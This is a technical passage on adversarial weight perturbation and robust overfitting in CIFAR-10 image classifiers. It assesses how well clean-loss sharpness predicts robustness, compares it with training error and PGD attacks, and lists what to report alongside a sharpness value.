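Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) applies the idea behind SAM to the robust loss. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, wrote the robust loss plus its sharpness as

R(w) + [R(w + ν) − R(w)] = R(w + ν)

so minimising R at the worst nearby weights lowers both together. For each batch, the algorithm

1. runs PGD on the images with the current weights;
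2. moves each layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images, by a fixed fraction of the layer's norm;
3. computes the gradient at the shifted weights, takes a training step, and removes the shift.

The fixed fraction makes the neighbourhood relative, whereas SAM uses a single radius for the whole network. Wu, Xia and Wang found that one round of attack and one step on the weights were enough.

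Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, measured the benefit on a close relative of ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy under attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, at the best point in training and at the end:

| Training | Best | End |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| With AWP | 55.5% | 54.6% |

AWP adds 3.2 points at the best checkpoint and 9.5 at the end of training, so most of the final gain comes from preventing robust overfitting, which early stopping can also do.

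Preventing overfitting is different from making a network robust. Wu, Xia and Wang define the robust generalisation gap as robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. The loss gap, by contrast, compares robust and clean loss on the same images. In their network, plain adversarial training ended with robust accuracy of 84% on training images and 43% on test images, a gap of 41 points. Methods with a flatter robust loss had smaller gaps.

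Early stopping gave the flattest robust loss and the smallest generalisation gap, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images. It ended training when the network could classify only about 60% of attacked training images correctly. Robust accuracy on new images depends on robust accuracy on the training images and on how much of that accuracy carries over, which is the part flatness concerns. A network that gives the same answer to every image has no generalisation gap and can have a perfectly flat robust loss, but it isn't useful. Wu, Xia and Wang therefore conclude that flatness helps only if robust accuracy on the training images is also high.

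Yu and colleagues then varied the size of the weight perturbation. Small perturbations improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones reduced it substantially. They suggest that a network has limited capacity, and that resisting large weight changes leaves less for resisting attacks on images. They also found that perturbing the weights on attacked images with a low loss was enough to stop the overfitting, but perturbing them on attacked images with a high loss made robustness worse.

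They used this finding to build a method that perturbs the weights only to raise the loss on the easier attacked images. In another CIFAR-10 comparison, it raised the accuracy of adversarial training under 20 steps of PGD by 7.4 points, from 55.5% to 62.9%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the differences between class scores instead of the cross-entropy, the gain was 2.1 points, and AWP's gain fell from 3.1 points to 1.3. Flattening the robust loss therefore improves robustness, but by much less than the PGD results alone suggest.

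## How well would clean-loss sharpness work as a test?

Suppose an assessor wants to keep only the most robust of several adversarially trained networks. A rule that needs little compute would be to keep every network whose average-case clean-loss sharpness is below some cut-off. The 74 networks from 2021 are enough to count how often this rule would be right.

### Counting hits and false alarms

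Stutz and colleagues sorted their networks by robust error under AutoAttack and drew lines at 57% and 60%. Fourteen networks have a robust error below 57%, 22 lie between the two lines, and 38 have 60% or more. ("Most robust" is relative here, since even the best network fails on almost half the images.) The table shows how many networks in each group would pass at three different cut-offs:

| Pass if sharpness is at most | Robust error below 57% (14 networks) | 57% to 60% (22) | 60% or more (38) |
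|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.16 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

With a cutoff of 0.16, the rule passes 79% of the most robust group and 18% of the least robust. Of the 26 networks that pass, 11 (42%) belong to the most robust group, about twice that group's 19% share of the whole collection.

We can also judge the ranking without choosing a cut-off. If we pair each network in the most robust group with each one in the least robust group, the more robust network has the flatter clean loss in 80% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for random guessing.

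That is better than one might expect from the correlation of 0.27 between clean-loss sharpness and robust loss, because the network with weights clipped at 0.005 lowers the correlation a lot but counts as only one miss.

### How far to trust the count

The cut-off of 0.16 comes from the same 74 networks that it sorts, which makes it look better than it is. Raising it to 0.17 would pass five more networks, none of them in the most robust group.

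The rule looks excellent if it also requires a clean test error between 16.8% and 23%, but it would be a mistake to expect the same from new networks, because those limits were chosen only to fit these results. All 11 hits still pass, but only 4 of the 15 other networks do, so nearly three quarters of the networks that pass are now in the most robust group.

The sample is also small. A hit rate of 11 out of 14 would have a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 95% even if the 14 most robust networks were independent. They aren't, because the 11 hits come from only five methods: cyclic learning rates, label noise, AT-AWP, AutoAugment and extra unlabelled images.

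The value of a pass also depends on how common robust networks are among the candidates. The rule passes 79% of the most robust group and 25% of all other networks. If only one candidate in 20 were as robust as the top group, about 14% of the networks that passed would be that robust, and the rest would be false positives.

### Which networks the test gets wrong

At 0.16, the test misses three of the most robust networks. One is the clipped network, and the other two come from TRADES, where λ is the strength of the penalty:

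| TRADES setting | Clean-loss sharpness | Robust error | Passes at 0.16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.16 | 61.9% | Yes |
| λ = 3 | 0.20 | 59.1% | No |
| λ = 6 | 0.21 | 56.7% | No |
| λ = 9 | 0.19 | 55.0% | No |

The test passes the least robust of the four and rejects the others.

The seven networks that pass despite a robust error of 60% or more fall into two groups. Four were trained with little pressure to resist attacks. One of them used TRADES with λ = 1, and the other three used a training attack that stopped within two steps of the network's first mistake. These four are accurate on clean images, with errors between 14.7% and 17.5%.

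The other three are less accurate, with clean errors between 23.5% and 25.0%. Two were trained with Entropy-SGD and one with a constant learning rate of 0.05, so the optimiser may be the main reason their clean loss is flat.

These errors would become more common if developers started choosing training methods by clean-loss sharpness. Developers can easily lower this sharpness by weakening the training attack, but doing so also makes the network less robust.

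### A simpler number does better

A proxy should at least predict robustness better than simple measurements such as the clean error on the training images, which takes a single pass through the data and no changes to the weights or the images. Networks with severe robust overfitting usually classify almost all of their clean training images correctly. The baseline misclassifies 0.3% of them, while the network trained with extra unlabelled images misclassifies 12.6%.

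In the next table, each measure's cut-off is chosen so that exactly 26 networks pass, which makes the comparison fair. For training error, *higher* counts as better. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the measure ranks a network from the most robust group above one from the least robust group.

| Measure | Below 57% (14) | 57% to 60% (22) | 60% or more (38) | Pairs in the right order |
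|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case clean-loss sharpness | 11 | 8 | 7 | 80% |
| Average-case robust-loss sharpness | 12 | 10 | 4 | 94% |
| Clean training error | 13 | 9 | 4 | 98% |
| Robust error under PGD | 14 | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Clean training error works better as a test than either kind of sharpness, because so much of the variation in robustness here comes from overfitting. Clean-loss sharpness may work largely for the same reason, but it detects the overfitted networks less well. Training error isn't a general measure of robustness, since an untrained network gets about 90% of its training images wrong and the test would count it as robust.

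PGD separates the most and least robust groups perfectly. The comparison slightly favors it because Stutz and colleagues measured the PGD and AutoAttack errors on the same 1,000 images, so the two share some sampling noise.

### Watching a single training run

Sharpness might be more useful for tracking one network through training than for comparing different networks. The architecture, data and training method stay fixed, which removes most of the differences that confuse such comparisons. The task is also easier, because the assessor only needs to notice when robustness starts to decline.

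Stutz and colleagues' baseline was most robust at pass 60 of 150. They found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue of its clean loss and its worst-case clean-loss sharpness both rose with robust overfitting. Average-case clean-loss sharpness, the version used in the cut-off test, didn't follow robust overfitting well.

The radius also matters here. At ξ = 0.001, ordinary fluctuations during training made the changes in worst-case sharpness hard to see. A radius of 0.005 was again too large. A radius of 0.003 worked, but someone monitoring a different network would not know in advance which radius to use.

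A rise in the eigenvalue is also ambiguous, because weight decay or a cut in the learning rate can cause it. A learning-rate cut raised the eigenvalue even in Xu and Zhang's ordinary network, which was never adversarially robust.

Robust-loss sharpness can miss overfitting. Stutz and colleagues found that when a network was trained with label smoothing, its robust loss on test images still increased late in training, but the network didn't move into a sharper region. Anyone using an increase in sharpness to decide when to stop would therefore have kept training.

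Measuring the overfitting directly is simpler. To decide when to stop training, Stutz and colleagues attacked 500 held-out images after every fifth pass, using seven steps of PGD and five random starts. This takes 35 gradient computations per image, or about 525,000 over a whole run, which adds less than 1% to the roughly 60 million that training needs. Worst-case clean-loss sharpness, the kind that does follow overfitting, needs 200 per image with the settings in the supplement.

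### The Weight-Curvature Index

In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Xu and Zhang proposed another way to monitor training, the Weight-Curvature Index, which combines the size of the weights with the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. It uses the loss on attacked images, so it measures robust-loss curvature and can't replace an attack.

Within a training run, the index followed the gap in robustness between training and test images, but it also fluctuated in ways that Xu and Zhang did not explain.

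After 100 passes of adversarial training, their algorithm began computing the index and lowered the learning rate to keep the index stable. Thresholds anywhere between 10 and 100 prevented robust overfitting, and the resulting network had higher clean and robust accuracy than networks from plain adversarial training or early stopping.

The extra computation raised the training time they reported on CIFAR-10 from 108 to 699 seconds, about 6.5 times as long, and the increase was nearly sevenfold on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They suggested computing the index only every few passes. In the 2026 version, they instead estimate the largest eigenvalues and the gradient noise at saved points in training, and describe this as a diagnostic to run afterwards, not as a training method. Citing a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, they also write that no single measure is a universal, reliable indicator of robust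 generalisation.

### What each measurement costs

The settings in the supplement give a rough estimate of how long each measurement takes. A forward pass runs an image through the network once. A gradient computation adds a backward pass and takes about as long as three forward passes.

| Measurement | Work per image | Includes an attack on the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case clean-loss sharpness | 11 forward passes | No |
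| Worst-case clean-loss sharpness | 200 gradient computations | No |
| Robust loss and error under PGD | 200 gradient computations | Yes |
| Average-case robust-loss sharpness | 400 gradient computations | Yes |
| Worst-case robust-loss sharpness | 400 gradient computations | Yes |

Measuring average-case clean-loss sharpness takes less than one-fiftieth of the compute needed to run the PGD attack. Measuring the worst-case version saves no compute, because it replaces the search over images with an equally long search over weights.

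Robust-loss sharpness makes little sense as a proxy for robustness, because to compute it an assessor must first measure the network's robust loss, which already shows whether the network is robust. Measuring that loss again at changed weights may help a researcher explain *why* a network is robust, which was the purpose of the 2021 study.

The attacks should also be equally strong at the original and changed weights. Stutz and colleagues describe ten random starts for the original weights but mention none for the changed weights. If they used a single start for the changed weights, they would have underestimated the robust loss there, and therefore the sharpness.

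Measuring clean-loss sharpness takes much less computation than attacking the network, but the saving is small compared with the computation needed to train the network. Attacking 1,000 images with 20 steps of PGD and ten starts takes 200,000 gradient computations, about half of what adversarial training uses in one of its 150 passes through the training data. AutoAttack takes longer than PGD. Stutz and colleagues evaluated only 1,000 images because both AutoAttack and their robust-loss sharpness measurements took long to run.

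### When would anyone want a proxy?

A proxy for robustness would be useful to someone who can't attack the network directly, but measuring sharpness requires the weights, which are also enough to compute the gradients that PGD needs. Someone without the weights can't measure sharpness but can still run an attack such as Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs.

Clean-loss sharpness is a poor safeguard for someone who distrusts the attack, because the high confidence that can make PGD fail also flattens the clean loss. It is better to run an attack that doesn't use gradients, or to test the model on adversarial images made for a similar network.

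The remaining use is the first round of a large search, where someone has hundreds of networks and can't fully evaluate each one. Passing only networks with a sharpness of at most 0.16 would have cut the number to evaluate from 74 to 26 and kept the most robust one, but lost three of the best 14. Even here, a small attack is a strong alternative. With the compute needed to measure sharpness on 1,000 images, an assessor could attack about 180 images with 20 steps of PGD from one start. The resulting error rate would have a standard error of nearly four percentage points, which is too imprecise to rank similar networks but easily precise enough to identify one with no robustness.

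The sharpness measurement could also use fewer images. But changing the number of images wouldn't correct most of its mistakes, because they come from networks whose clean loss is flat or sharp for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### What to report with a sharpness value

A clean-loss sharpness value means little by itself, because choices that have nothing to do with the network's robustness can change it many times over. Anyone who publishes one should state at least the following:

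- The radius, and whether the value is average-case or worst-case. In Stutz and colleagues' plots of average-case robust-loss sharpness, the scale runs to 0.4 at ξ = 0.25, to 2 at ξ = 0.5 and to 20 at ξ = 1.
- The normalisation. For the baseline, scaling random directions layer by layer gave steps with an average length of 33.1, while scaling them filter by filter gave 21.5 and made the loss look flatter. It also matters whether the biases and the normalisation layers' own parameters can move.
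- The data, including the number of images and whether they come from the training or the test set. Average-case robust-loss sharpness never exceeds 2.6 on test images in the 2021 collection, but the plot for training images runs to 10. The number of random weight changes and the spread between them belong here too.
- The architecture and the training method, including the learning-rate schedule and whether the weights come from the end of training or from early stopping. A cut-off that suits one ResNet-18 collection has no known meaning for other networks.
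- A direct measurement of robustness on the same weights, with the type of attack, the perturbation limit, and the numbers of steps, random starts and images. Reporting clean loss and robust loss as well as robust error lets readers calculate the loss gap and see whether a low loss merely reflects low confidence.
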